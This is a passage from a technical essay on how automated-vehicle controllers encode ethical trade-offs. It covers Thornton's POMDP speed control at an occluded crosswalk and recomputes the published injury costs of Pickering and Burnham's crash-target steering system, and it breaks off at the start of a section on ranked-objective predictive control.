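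Thornton studied this problem in the same Stanford thesis as the double-yellow-line experiments. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) presents an early version of the work, simulating a two-lane campus road where a large vehicle hides part of a crosswalk. The steering controller had only one path to follow around the vehicle, so the only ethical choice was how fast to drive.

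### The problem in mathematical form

A Markov decision process is a model of decisions made step by step, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. If the decision-maker can't see part of the state, the process is partially observable, and engineers call it a POMDP. Thornton's had five ingredients:

- The state combines the car's speed (up to 10 m/s, in steps of 1 m/s), its position on a 60 m path (in steps of 0.5 m), and whether a pedestrian is crossing. That makes about 2,600 possible states.
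- The actions are eleven speed settings, from 0% to 100% of the desired speed.
- The observations are whether a detector reports a pedestrian and how much of the road ahead is out of view. A laser scanner's view becomes a grid of 10,080 tiles, and the software counts the tiles it can't observe.
- The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, including the chance that someone starts to cross.
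- The reward scores each state and action: +100 for reaching the end of the path, −50 for failing to yield to a crossing pedestrian, and −5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when no crossing pedestrian is visible.

The −50 penalty applies at every step in which the car keeps moving while someone crosses, so its total effect depends on both its size and how often the controller makes a decision.

### Updating the belief

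Since the car can't observe the space behind the van, it stores a probability that someone is crossing there. This is its belief, and each cycle revises it in two stages. The transition model first accounts for people who may have started or finished crossing. The software then multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting the latest observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

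b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one, T is the transition model, and O is the probability of observation o in state s′.

Suppose the belief that someone is in the crosswalk is 20%. Over one step, a person who is crossing has a 90% chance of still being there, and there is a 5% chance that someone enters an empty crosswalk. Before any new sensor reading, the belief becomes 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22, or 22%.

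Now say half the crosswalk is visible, so the detector reports a crossing pedestrian 50% of the time. It also gives a false alarm on an empty crosswalk 2% of the time. If it reports nothing, the two products are 0.22 × 0.50 = 0.110 for a pedestrian and 0.78 × 0.98 = 0.764 for an empty crosswalk. The new probability of a pedestrian is 0.110 / 0.874, or 13%. If the detector reports someone, the same calculation gives 88%.

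If the van hides the whole crosswalk, the detector is equally likely to report nothing whether or not a pedestrian is there, so the estimated probability of a pedestrian stays at 22%.

Thornton's first observation model was much cruder. When the crosswalk was empty, a report and no report were equally likely, and a crossing pedestrian raised the chance of a report by only 30%. The number of hidden tiles doesn't seem to have affected those odds. Such weak evidence changes the belief slowly. Thornton named the observation model as the part most in need of improvement.

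### From a list of values to a reward

For the version used on a real car, Thornton derived the rewards from a list of people and values. The method comes from Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), *Value Sensitive Design*, which proposes accounting for human values throughout the design of a technology, using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) adapted it to the crosswalk in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*.

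Thornton explains the steps in a section of Keeling, Evans and colleagues (2019), *Four Perspectives on What Matters for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. The first list of stakeholders contained the car, its occupants, the pedestrian who might be crossing, the authority behind the traffic laws, and the illegally parked van. Thornton then grouped the values at stake by what the controller could measure.

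| Values | What the controller measures | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, legality, care and respect for others, respect for authority, fairness and reciprocity | Speed, distance to the crosswalk, whether someone is crossing | Penalty for approaching fast while someone is crossing |
| Mobility, individual autonomy | Speed | Bonus for speed while nobody is crossing |
| Trust and transparency, through a smooth ride | Change in speed | Penalty for abrupt changes |

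In symbols, the three terms are:

R_safe = −[ζv² / (d + ε) + η if d = 0], only while someone is crossing

R_eff = λv, only while nobody is crossing

R_smooth = −ξ(aΔt)²

Here v is speed, d the distance to the crosswalk, a the acceleration and Δt the length of a step. The buffer ε prevents division by zero, η is an extra penalty at the crosswalk, and ζ, λ and ξ are weights. Braking steadily to a stop within a distance d takes a deceleration of v²/(2d), so the main safety penalty is roughly proportional to the deceleration needed.

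Because five values share one term, a designer can't give fairness to the pedestrian more weight without also giving legality more. The mobility bonus counts only the car's own speed, so making a person wait at the kerb carries no penalty. The list also leaves out drivers behind the car. Gerdes, Thornton and Millar, in Meyer and Beiker's *Road Vehicle Automation 6* (2019), warn that an overcautious car slows those drivers down and may provoke some of them into risky overtaking. They also point out that designers can sometimes remove a conflict by changing the road. At this crosswalk, keeping illegally parked vans away would help more than any choice of weights.

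Combining the reward with the belief shows how the car's speed depends on both. If b is the probability that someone is crossing, the expected reward for speed v at this step, leaving out smoothness, is

(1 − b)λv − bζv² / (d + ε)

The scores here use λ = 1, ζ = 2, d + ε = 5 m and the three beliefs from the worked example. Higher scores are better.

| Belief that someone is crossing | 8 m/s | 4 m/s | Stopped | Best of the three |
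|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (half the crosswalk visible, no report) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 8 m/s |
| 22% (view completely blocked) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0 | 4 m/s |
| 88% (detector reports someone) | −21.6 | −5.2 | 0 | Stopped |

If speed is unconstrained, the best speed is (1 − b)λ(d + ε) / (2bζ), which is 8.4 m/s when b is 13%, 4.4 m/s when b is 22% and 0.2 m/s when b is 88%.

Using these invented weights on a real road would be reckless, because stopping from 8 m/s in 5 m takes a deceleration of 6.4 m/s² even if braking starts instantly. Raising ζ from 2 to 20 cuts the best speed at a 13% probability of a pedestrian from 8.4 m/s to 0.8 m/s. So even when that probability is perfectly accurate, setting the speed requires someone to choose how much travel delay to accept for a given reduction in danger.

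### A shortcut that never looks round the corner

That comparison covers a single step. A full solution would also have to plan for every belief that might arise later, which is usually too much computation. Thornton used an approximation called QMDP. It first uses dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, to solve the problem for a car that can see everything:

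Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. On the road, the controller weights these values by the belief b(s) and picks the action with the highest sum, Σ b(s)Q(s, a). The heavy computation is done before the car sets off, so engineers can inspect the policy in advance.

The drawback is that every Q is calculated as if the car will know the true state from the next step onwards. For example, a car might be stopped behind the van with a 50% belief that a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. Waiting one step carries a penalty of 1, and edging out far enough to see carries a penalty of 2. Driving on carries no penalty if the crosswalk is empty and 100 if it isn't, so 50 on average. Under QMDP, the car will learn the answer whatever it does, so waiting beats edging out. One step later the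 van still blocks the view and the calculation gives the same result, so the car waits forever, even though it could get the information only by moving.

Thornton considered QMDP suitable here because the actions don't gather information, but this premise is only partly true. The car's path is fixed, so it can't swing wide for a better angle, but its position along that path determines how much of the crosswalk its sensors can see.

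### Passing the speed to the steering controller

The target speed is the desired speed multiplied by the chosen setting, so a setting of 30% turns a desired 10 m/s into a target of 3 m/s. A simple speed controller accelerates or brakes in proportion to the difference between actual and target speed, while the predictive steering controller follows the path. The simulated car was a dynamic bicycle model with realistic limits on tyre grip.

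In Thornton's simulations, the link between speed and steering caused a failure. When a pedestrian was hidden behind the parked vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 m/s. The steering controller plans over a shorter distance at low speed, and by the time it needed a path around the parked vehicle, it could no longer find one. The car crept up behind the vehicle, and the simulation ended after 12 seconds. Thornton concluded that the car had been too conservative.

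A simpler rule, which lowered the speed as the number of hidden tiles rose, did get the car round the parked vehicle, but the car then sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. Only a controller with perfect knowledge of the pedestrian's position yielded properly. When the pedestrian was visible, all three methods stopped the car, although the POMDP version barely got round the parked vehicle and its speed fluctuated on the way.

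### On the closed course

Thornton's thesis describes two iterations of the design. Both used a POMDP solved by dynamic programming and were tested in real time on a closed road course. The first, which Thornton also describes in Keeling and colleagues, ran on an automated Ford Fusion. The baseline controller used for comparison tracked its set speed until it detected the pedestrian, then braked at the constant rate needed to stop at the crosswalk. The POMDP controller approached cautiously before the pedestrian came into view, but its acceleration commands were uneven, and Thornton listed smoothness as something to fix.

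This was progress from the simulated car that got stuck, but the baseline was easy to beat because it had no caution built in for blocked views. A fixed rule, such as never passing a crosswalk at more than 5 m/s when the view of it is blocked, would also have slowed the car in advance, and the comparison doesn't show that the POMDP is better than such a rule.

Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, describe what appears to be the second iteration. It has separate rewards for legality and safety, and it adds the pedestrian's posture (distracted, walking or stopped) to the state. Posture matters because seeing a person doesn't reveal what they will do. Gerdes, Thornton and Millar give the example of a man standing beside a crosswalk and looking down at a device. His intention is unclear from 10 m away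 and remains so closer up.

Kapania and colleagues compared this POMDP design with their own controller, which switches between four modes: driving, yielding, hard braking and speeding up. They simulated 750 crossings with each, at a speed limit of 4.5 m/s. Both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian every time. The POMDP braked more gently in some cases, but it also slowed for people who were waiting for the car to go past. Kapania's controller kept its speed until the pedestrian moved, and if it was too late to stop, it accelerated to clear the crosswalk.

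The comparison was somewhat unfair to the POMDP because the researchers fixed the posture at "stopped", which removed the information that the second iteration had added. Their own controller also requires the pedestrian's position, which a parked van would hide. They tested this controller on a real car with a virtual pedestrian. When the pedestrian stepped out 2.5 seconds ahead of the car, the car braked at 5 m/s² and overshot its stopping point by nearly 2.5 m because the brakes responded late. It still stopped short of the crosswalk because the stopping point was set 5 m before it.

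### Does this matter more than crash dilemmas?

Much writing on the ethics of self-driving cars starts from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that the problem misdescribes the technology. The person at the switch makes one decision with known results, whereas a car makes a long series of decisions based on probabilities. Training a car on trolley cases wouldn't help, because engineers would first have to specify the right answer. In Roff's view, engineers make the important moral choices when they specify the car's objectives and rewards.

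If each car in a fleet of 10,000 passes five blocked crosswalks a day, the fleet chooses how much to slow 50,000 times a day, always with the same weights. Suryana and colleagues note that human drivers settle such trade-offs case by case, while automated cars have to encode them across all vehicles. Even safe human drivers accept some risk when they weigh the chance of a hidden pedestrian against their other aims, which *Automated Driving Safety* calls "conscious risk taking."

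Roff makes one mistake about designs like Stanford's in assuming that the car learns from many episodes of trial and error. Thornton's controller computed its policy, without learning, from a model and rewards that people had written, so those people's choices affected the car's behavior more directly.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that the car needs a value for each outcome as well as its probability, and that trolley cases help to settle those values. Goodall's crash formula also uses both probabilities and values.

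One of Keeling's examples has a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. The car can brake, in which case the crowd will die, or save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is morally permissible for the car to brake. If so, a reward that counts only the total harm is wrong, however well the car estimates the probabilities.

Keeling shows that trolley cases can rule out a bad reward function, but a choice between one death and five doesn't determine the ratio of λ to ζ needed at the crosswalk. Roff therefore has the stronger case about where designers of everyday driving should put their effort. Frequency alone doesn't justify that focus, because most of those 50,000 crosswalks will be empty. Keeling and Roff also disagree less than their titles suggest, since Keeling agrees that philosophers don't need to write collision algorithms and wants their conclusions to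 inform value sensitive design.

### How newer planners treat hidden road users

A later approach adds an emergency brake as a backup to the POMDP. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) reports simulations of this combination in scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. With some reward settings, the car never needed the emergency brake, while with others it passed the obstruction faster but needed the emergency brake every time to avoid a collision. The settings were difficult to choose, and the choice between them reflects an ethical preference, because the faster car relies on a single late intervention to keep the pedestrian safe.

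Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review planners that treat a blocked view as a separate mode with a smaller set of safe positions and speeds. Reactive planners switch to a fallback once a hazard is confirmed, while proactive planners, such as branching MPC, prepare for several futures at once. At a crosswalk that is partly hidden from view, one branch would continue and the other would stop. Both branches begin with the same control inputs, so the car can delay choosing until it has seen more.

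If the stopping branch is a hard constraint, the probability of a pedestrian no longer affects how fast the car may go. Suppose someone could appear 5 m ahead, and the car can brake at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. Its speed then has to stay below about 6.9 m/s, whether the estimated probability is 1% or 50%. This protects pedestrians when the estimate is too low, but it slows the car just as much on a street that is nearly always empty. Zheng and colleagues note that designers can also weight the branches by probability or set a tolerated level of risk, which again requires them to decide how much danger to accept for less delay.

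Branching MPC also makes a milder form of QMDP's assumption. Its plan splits into branches at a chosen moment, which assumes the car will know by then which branch applies. If the van still blocks the view at that moment, the planner has to branch later and keep the car able to stop.

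## Choosing what to hit by predicted injury: the Ethical Steering Control System

Pickering and Burnham's Ethical Steering Control System (ESCS) acts when a collision has become unavoidable. It predicts how badly each available collision would injure people and steers into the one with the lowest total predicted injury. Gerdes and Thornton took the opposite view and deliberately left injury estimates out of their collision rules, because they doubted that a car could make them well. Thornton's crosswalk controller tries to avoid a collision, and its reward contains no estimate of how badly a pedestrian would be hurt.

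They tested it only in simulation, with a rigid barrier in the car's lane and pedestrians in the next one. The published numbers appear to contain an arithmetic error that reverses the result of the main example, and the simulated car turns far more sharply than real tyres allow. The design is still worth following step by step because its formulas are simple enough to check by hand and show how much the choice of what to hit can depend on the harm estimate.

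### From motorway lanes to a barrier

Pickering and Burnham trace the idea to a 2016 article in which Goodall described a crash with several possible targets and asked which one the car should choose. Pickering, Ashman and colleagues (2018), in *Model-to-Decision Approach for Autonomous Vehicle Convoy Collision Ethics*, gave a first answer for a convoy on a three-lane highway, where a car has to hit one of three vehicles ahead. They modelled the colliding vehicles as masses and springs, predicted the severity of each crash, and used a multi-criteria scoring method to pick the least severe. The approach is called "model-to-decision" because it models the crash before making the ethical choice.

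Pickering (2020), in *Systems Modelling and Ethical Decision Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, applied the method to a car facing a wall and either one or ten pedestrians. The thesis also covers crashes among automated cars that can communicate, in which the car that would suffer the least harm becomes the "lead decision-maker" and decides which car hits which.

Gilbert, Petrovic and colleagues modelled the motorway case again in 2021, in more detail, in *Multi-attribute decision making on mitigating a collision of an autonomous vehicle*. An automated car is travelling at 70 mph in the middle lane when the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. All three lanes have vehicles ahead and behind, so whichever lane the car takes, it will hit one vehicle and another will hit it. In the basic case, staying in the middle lane leads to impacts at 11.5 m/s in front and 11.1 m/s behind. Changing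 lanes lowers these to 4.0 and 9.0 m/s. The two outer lanes score equally, and the car takes the slow lane, next to the hard shoulder.

The simulator rules out any lane change that needs more grip than the tyres can provide or that would roll the car over. It also assumes that every vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and braking. The calculation took almost 1 second for the car itself and 4.8 seconds for the others. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that this is too slow for use on the road.

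The designers compared three standard methods for ranking the lanes. Their starting weights were 39% for each of the two impact speeds, 17% for the violence of the manoeuvre, and 4.5% for the time left before impact. One method, the analytical network process, then readjusts the weights according to how much each criterion influenced the ranking. This raised the weight on the time left to 64% and cut the weight on each impact speed to 8 or 9%. Although this almost reversed the designers' priorities, all three methods chose the same lane in the basic case.

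*Modelling and Simulation of an Autonomous Vehicle Ethical Steering Control System (ESCS)* (D'Souza, Burnham and Pickering, 2022) added explicit control of the steering angle, using the kinematic bicycle model, and of the speed of every automated vehicle in the crash. It again simulated a three-lane highway. Pickering and Burnham reused much of this simulation for the barrier and the pedestrians.

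### The scene and its assumptions

The road is straight, with lanes 3.5 m wide, and the car starts in the middle of its lane. The barrier and the pedestrians are both about 10 m ahead. The car always brakes, and it can either stay on course and hit the barrier or steer into the pedestrians. Pickering and Burnham vary the starting speed (12, 16 or 20 m/s), the number of occupants (none, one or two) and the number of pedestrians (none to four).

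The simulation makes several assumptions:

- The car holds one steering angle until impact, either zero or 0.15 radians.
- It brakes at up to 5 m/s² with no delay, and steering does not reduce the braking available.
- Each occupant weighs 80 kg and sits in the front.
- Every person counts equally, inside or outside the car.
- A pedestrian's injury depends only on impact speed. Age and the shape of the car make no difference.
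- If the car steers into a group, it hits everyone in it at the same speed, and its occupants are unharmed.
- The car knows the distances, the number of people in each place, and that the barrier is rigid.

The last two are not on Pickering and Burnham's list, but their cost formula depends on them. Some of these facts would be much harder for a car's sensors to detect than others. Seat sensors can count occupants, but a laser scanner may not be able to tell a concrete barrier from a hollow plastic one of the same shape, and the crush model applies only to rigid barriers. The rule also has no term for uncertainty about whether the objects detected in the next lane are people.

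Impact speed follows from the starting speed, the braking and the distance. From 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² over 10 m gives

v = √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10) = √300 = 17.32 m/s

and the car arrives after 0.54 seconds.

### From impact speed to crush

For the barrier, Pickering and Burnham measure severity by how far the front of the car crumples. They treat the car as a mass m on a spring of stiffness k:

m d²x/dt² + kx = 0

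Here x is the depth of crush. The spring stops the car when it has absorbed all the energy of motion, so ½mv² = ½kx², and the greatest crush is

x = v √(m / k)

The stiffness comes from a finite element simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris hitting a rigid wall at 15.6 m/s (35 mph), the speed of the standard American frontal crash test. The simulation divides the vehicle into many small pieces and calculates the forces among them. Pickering and Burnham plotted force against crush and fitted a straight line by least squares. Its slope is 894.3 kN/m, so each extra centimetre of crush takes about 9 kN more force.

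At the test speed, the spring model predicts a crush of 0.584 m, compared with 0.5625 m in the detailed simulation and 0.562 m in an actual crash test, so it overestimates the crush by about 4%. It is less accurate for deceleration, giving a peak, v√(k/m), of about 43 g, compared with 55 g in the detailed simulation. Pickering's thesis scored head and chest acceleration as well as crush, but the later study scores only crush. This omission matters because sudden deceleration can injure people even when the cabin keeps its shape.

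The simple formula does have the advantage of speed, since a computer can evaluate one square root almost instantly. In one two-car example, Pickering reports that calculating how to adjust the cars' structures took 258 seconds with the full crash model and 0.9 seconds with a table of stored results. Both times are longer than the 0.54 seconds the car has before it reaches the barrier.

With two occupants the Yaris weighs 1,407 kg, and at 17.32 m/s the formula gives

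x = 17.32 × √(1,407 / 894,300) = 0.687 m

The car's designers allowed for 0.59 m of crush, beyond which the wreckage starts to intrude on the cabin. With one occupant, the impact crushes the front by 0.667 m. A second occupant adds mass, which increases the crush and makes the same impact slightly worse for the first.

### Five levels of injury

Crush depth in metres cannot be compared directly with pedestrian impact speed in metres per second, so Pickering and Burnham put both on a scale of five injury levels, from E (least severe) to A (most severe). They number the levels n = 1 to 5 and set the cost per person at (n!)², where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The cost for level 4, for example, is (1 × 2 × 3 × 4)² = 576.

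| Level | Crush, for an occupant | Impact speed, for a pedestrian | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (1) | 0.268 m | 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 1 |
| D (2) | 0.423 m | 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 4 |
| C (3) | 0.578 m | 15.6 m/s (35 mph) | 36 |
| B (4) | 0.733 m | 20.1 m/s (45 mph) | 576 |
| A (5) | 0.887 m | 24.6 m/s (55 mph) | 14,400 |

The levels are fuzzy sets, which means that a value can belong partly to one level and partly to the next. Its two memberships add up to 1, and the nearer level has the larger share. A crush halfway between C and B has a membership of 0.5 in each. The cost of a collision is then

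cost = (u_high × N_high + u_low × N_low) × number of people

where the u's are the memberships in the higher and lower of the two neighbouring levels and the N's are the costs of those levels. Despite the name, this is ordinary straight-line interpolation between the costs in the table.

The utilitarian version of the car compares the predicted injury to its occupants if it hits the barrier with the predicted injury to the pedestrians if it hits them, and steers towards whichever is lower, while the "deontological" version stays on course.

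### The published results

An empty car always hits the barrier, since nobody is inside to be hurt. With people on board, the published costs are as follows.

| Starting speed | Impact speed | Each pedestrian | Barrier, one occupant | Barrier, two occupants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 6.6 m/s | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| 16 m/s | 12.5 m/s | 13.4 | 16.0 | 38.0 |
| 20 m/s | 17.3 m/s | 238.2 | 264.4 | 390.2 |

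The car compares the cost of hitting the barrier with the pedestrian cost multiplied by the number of pedestrians, and chooses the lower. With one occupant, it hits the barrier at 12 m/s but steers into a single pedestrian at 16 and 20 m/s. With two occupants, it steers into a single pedestrian at all three speeds. At 16 m/s it also steers into two pedestrians, because their combined cost of 26.8 is less than the barrier's 38.0.

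Pickering and Burnham's written description of the 16 m/s cases differs from the table. They write that the car with one occupant hits the barrier and the car with two occupants hits at most one pedestrian. But their summed costs for the utilitarian car, 1,096 with one occupant and 1,531 with two, match the table.

At 12 m/s (about 43 km/h), the impact is slightly below the bottom of the scale, so the formula gives a small negative membership and a cost just under 1 per pedestrian. But pedestrians do suffer serious injuries at that speed. Pickering and Burnham cite a British survey of 108 collisions in which a third of the pedestrians hit at 20 to 30 km/h were severely injured.

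### The 20 m/s example, recomputed

The car in the main example has two occupants and faces two pedestrians. Its crush of 0.687 m lies between levels C and B, and Pickering and Burnham give the memberships as 0.2946 for C and 0.7054 for B. They report a cost of 390.2 for hitting the barrier and 476.4 for hitting the pedestrians, so the car hits the barrier.

Level B costs 576 and level C costs 36, so their own formula gives

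barrier: (0.7054 × 576 + 0.2946 × 36) × 2 = 416.9 × 2 = 833.8

The published figure results from attaching each membership to the wrong level:

(0.2946 × 576 + 0.7054 × 36) × 2 = 195.1 × 2 = 390.2

The pedestrian figure is correct. An impact at 17.32 m/s has memberships of 0.6255 in C and 0.3745 in B, so

pedestrians: (0.3745 × 576 + 0.6255 × 36) × 2 = 238.2 × 2 = 476.4

The crush is much nearer to B than to C, so the cost per occupant should be nearer to 576 than to 36, as 416.9 is. Pickering's thesis has the weights the right way round in a similar case, where the crush has memberships of 0.518 in B and 0.482 in C. The total cost for two occupants there is 631.4, which matches the formula.

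The correction reverses the choice. The barrier's cost is now 833.8 and the two pedestrians' is 476.4, so the car steers into the pedestrians. It would also steer into three pedestrians (714.7), but would hit the barrier to avoid four (952.9). The row for one occupant at 20 m/s has the same error. Its barrier cost should be about 348 instead of 264.4, but the car would still hit one pedestrian but not two, so no decision changes. The barrier costs at 12 and 16 m/s are right.

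The corrected answer is still unreliable, because the spring model overstates crush at high speed. For a 1,396 kg car hitting a wall at 18.06 m/s, Pickering's more elaborate crash model predicts about 0.66 m of crush, while the single spring gives 0.71 m, about 8% more. If the spring overstates the 0.687 m by a similar proportion, the true figure is around 0.63 or 0.64 m. The system ranks hitting the barrier and hitting the two pedestrians equally when the crush is 0.636 m. So whether the car hits the pedestrians depends on a few millimetres of crush, which no model of this kind can predict.

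### What the scale decides

Pickering and Burnham chose the factorial-squared costs to make the car avoid severe collisions and did not derive them from injury data. Other sets of numbers would serve the same purpose. The simplest alternative is the level numbers themselves, 1 to 5. The crush of 0.687 m then has a cost of 3.71 and the pedestrian impact a cost of 3.37.

| Cost scale | Barrier, two occupants | Two pedestrians | Three pedestrians | What the car does with three |
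|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 5 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 | Takes the barrier |
| Factorial squared | 833.8 | 476.4 | 714.7 | Hits the pedestrians |

The two scales lead to opposite choices from the same predicted injuries. An occupant in this crash counts the same as 1.75 pedestrians on the factorial scale and 1.1 on the linear scale. A steep scale gives extra weight to whoever is predicted to be injured worst. A designer could defend that, but only with confidence in the predictions, because a steep scale also magnifies their errors.

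Pickering found that a 10% error in mass changes the energy of a crash by about 10%, and a 10% error in speed changes it by about 20%. The effect on the cost can be far larger. If the car in the main example overestimates its impact speed by 10%, the predicted crush rises to 0.756 m. This is just past level B, where the interpolated cost starts climbing towards 14,400, so the barrier's cost rises from 834 to about 5,300. Each pedestrian's cost rises only from 238 to 447, because 19 m/s is still below level B on the pedestrian scale. The car would then hit up to eleven people to avoid the barrier, compared with at most three if it had the correct speed.

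The way the two columns match crush depths to pedestrian impact speeds matters at least as much as the costs. Level C equates a crush of 0.578 m with hitting a pedestrian at 35 mph. That crush is within the 0.59 m the designers allowed for, and Pickering and Burnham themselves call anything below that limit low risk. In the British survey, by contrast, every pedestrian hit at 50 to 60 km/h (31 to 37 mph) was severely injured or killed. The survey is small, but the difference between the two groups is large.

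The crush levels seem to have come from the range of crashes the group simulated. Their end points, 0.2681 and 0.8874 m, are the smallest and largest entries in Pickering's table of predicted crush for cars of different masses hitting a wall at different speeds. The table shows how far the car's structure is crushed and gives no threshold for occupant injury.

The clearest example is a car with one occupant travelling at 16 m/s. Hitting the barrier would crush the front by 0.48 m, well within its design limit, and has a cost of 16.0. Hitting a pedestrian at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) has a lower cost, 13.4, so the car steers into the pedestrian. In the survey, 65% of the pedestrians hit at 40 to 50 km/h were severely injured and another 13% died. The system gives everyone equal weight, as its designers intended, but still sacrifices a pedestrian to spare an occupant a crash that the car was built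 to absorb. This unstated preference for occupants comes from the harm estimate.

Pickering's thesis treats crush more sensibly, counting it as a cost only beyond 0.59 m. Below that, the cost comes from head and chest acceleration, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. This in effect counts one measurement twice, because both figures come from the deceleration of the car, and in the thesis's results the chest figure is always about 0.79 times the head figure. The double counting changes the outcome in one scenario, where a car with two occupants can hit a wall or one pedestrian at 11.6 m/s. Hitting the pedestrian has a cost of 7.03. Hitting the wall has a cost of 6.98 from head acceleration alone, so on that measure the car would choose the wall. Chest acceleration also has a cost of 6.98, which raises the wall's total to √(6.98² + 6.98²) = 9.9, so the car hits the pedestrian.

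Pickering also simulated the same scenario with a car that can stiffen or soften its front structure just before impact. A softer front uses more of the available crush distance and slows the occupants more gently, which lowers the cost of hitting the wall to 6.6. The car then hits the wall instead of the pedestrian, with no change to its ethical rule.

### Whether the car could make the choice

All of this assumes the car can reach the pedestrians. In the simulation, the swerve follows a circle of radius 16.9 m. After 10 m the car has moved 3.3 m sideways, nearly a full lane, and points 36 degrees across the road. At 20 m/s, that curve requires about 2.4 g of lateral acceleration, which is more than tyres can provide, as the bicycle-model example showed.

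Gilbert and colleagues' motorway simulator would have ruled out the swerve into the pedestrians, because it limits a car's turning rate to the available sideways acceleration divided by its speed. With their limit of 8.5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s can turn at 0.43 radians per second at most, and the swerve needs 1.19. The later barrier study leaves this check out.

Suppose instead that the tyres can supply 8 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. The next table shows what the car can do in the 10 m available if it uses all its grip either to steer or to brake.

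| Starting speed | Sideways acceleration the study's steering needs | Sideways movement if the car only steers | Impact speed if the car only brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 8.5 m/s² | 2.8 m | None (stops in 9 m) |
| 16 m/s | 15.2 m/s² | 1.6 m | 9.8 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 23.7 m/s² | 1.0 m | 15.5 m/s |

At 20 m/s the car moves about 1 m sideways. A small car about 1.7 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane is still almost entirely in that lane after the move, so if the barrier fills the lane, the car hits it regardless of the preferences programmed into the software. At 16 m/s the car ends up straddling the lane line, where it might hit both the barrier and a pedestrian.

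At 12 m/s the tyres could nearly manage the swerve, but a car that braked harder would not need to swerve. The collision is unavoidable only because the simulation limits braking to 5 m/s². At the 8 m/s² that Gilbert and colleagues allow, the car would stop a metre short of the barrier. A car with ordinary tyres therefore does not face the choice that the study describes at any of the three speeds.

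Braking harder also lowers the cost more than choosing a target does. At 20 m/s, braking in a straight line at 8 m/s² lowers the cost of hitting the barrier with two occupants from 834 to about 329, while steering into the two pedestrians and braking at 5 m/s² gives a cost of 476. At 16 m/s with one occupant, the cost of hitting the barrier falls from 16.0 to 3.1, far below the 13.4 for hitting a pedestrian. This effect does not appear in the simulation because its car can steer without losing any braking.

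A longer warning distance would make the swerve possible, but it would also let the car stop. At 20 m/s, changing lanes with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² takes nearly 19 m, and stopping takes 25 m. The car could therefore face a choice between the barrier and the pedestrians only in the few metres between those distances, and only if it had noticed neither of them sooner. At 12 m/s, it needs only 9 m to stop but 11 m to change lanes.

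### Staying on course is not deontology

Pickering and Burnham base their stay-on-course rule on Immanuel Kant's duty-based ethics. They find that the utilitarian car has lower total costs than the deontological one (1,096 versus 1,406 with one occupant, and 1,531 versus 2,150 with two).

No other rule could have done better than the utilitarian one in this comparison, because the utilitarian car always chooses the option with the lower cost and the comparison adds up those same costs.

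Most of the difference also comes from cases with no pedestrians, which account for 281 points of the 310-point gap between the two cars when they carry one occupant, and 430 of the 619 when they carry two. In these cases, the utilitarian car steers into an empty lane and harms no one, while the deontological car drives its occupants into the barrier, though no duty requires it to.

Pickering's thesis also reverses the layout, so the car is heading for the pedestrians and could swerve into the wall. The deontological car then runs over ten people at a cost of 3,276, whereas hitting the wall would have had a cost of 673 for its two occupants. Pickering and Burnham note that even an empty car following this rule could injure people if it started in the pedestrians' lane. A moral theory based on respect for persons would hardly require an empty car to run people over to avoid damage to itself.

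The rule probably comes from the trolley problem, where some philosophers hold that a bystander should not divert the trolley because killing is worse than letting die. That argument depends on the bystander not being involved yet. The car's software is already driving, and it brakes hard in both versions, so keeping the wheel straight is as much its action as turning it.

A duty-based rule closer to the usual meaning would forbid the car from steering into people who are otherwise safe. In the barrier scene, this rule gives the same result as staying on course, except that the car may use an empty lane. With ten pedestrians ahead and a wall to one side, the rule doesn't settle whether the car may put its own occupants at risk. D'Amato and colleagues would answer that the car owes its occupants a duty as well. Under Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of pedestrians above objects, the car would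 steer into the wall.

Pickering tested that last policy under the name "altruistic". The test covered four situations at 18 m/s, with the car initially heading towards either the wall or the pedestrians, and with either one pedestrian or ten. The totals were 2,002 for the utilitarian rule, 2,694 for the altruistic rule, 4,950 for the deontological rule and 7,207 for a "selfish" car that always hits the pedestrians. Pickering suggests the utilitarian and altruistic rules as candidates for a standard setting. Their totals differ only because the utilitarian car hits a single pedestrian and the altruistic car does not. A car following the altruistic rule has to recognise people, but it doesn't need a spring constant, injury levels or a way to weigh injuries to occupants against injuries to pedestrians.

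## Protecting road users in strict order: ranked objectives in predictive control

Pickering's "altruistic" car spares pedestrians whatever the consequences for its occupants, so it doesn't have to weigh the two groups' injuries against each other. Wang, Huang, Khajepour, Cao and Lv (2020) designed a controller with this kind of priority for unavoidable crashes. It combines model predictive control, a lexicographic order of road users, and potential fields, which are formulas that surround each obstacle with artificial repulsion. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes this type of framework as ranking road users and then reducing collision risk in descending order of rank.

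Earlier work at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where Khajepour is a professor, shows how such a controller fits together.

### Repulsion around obstacles

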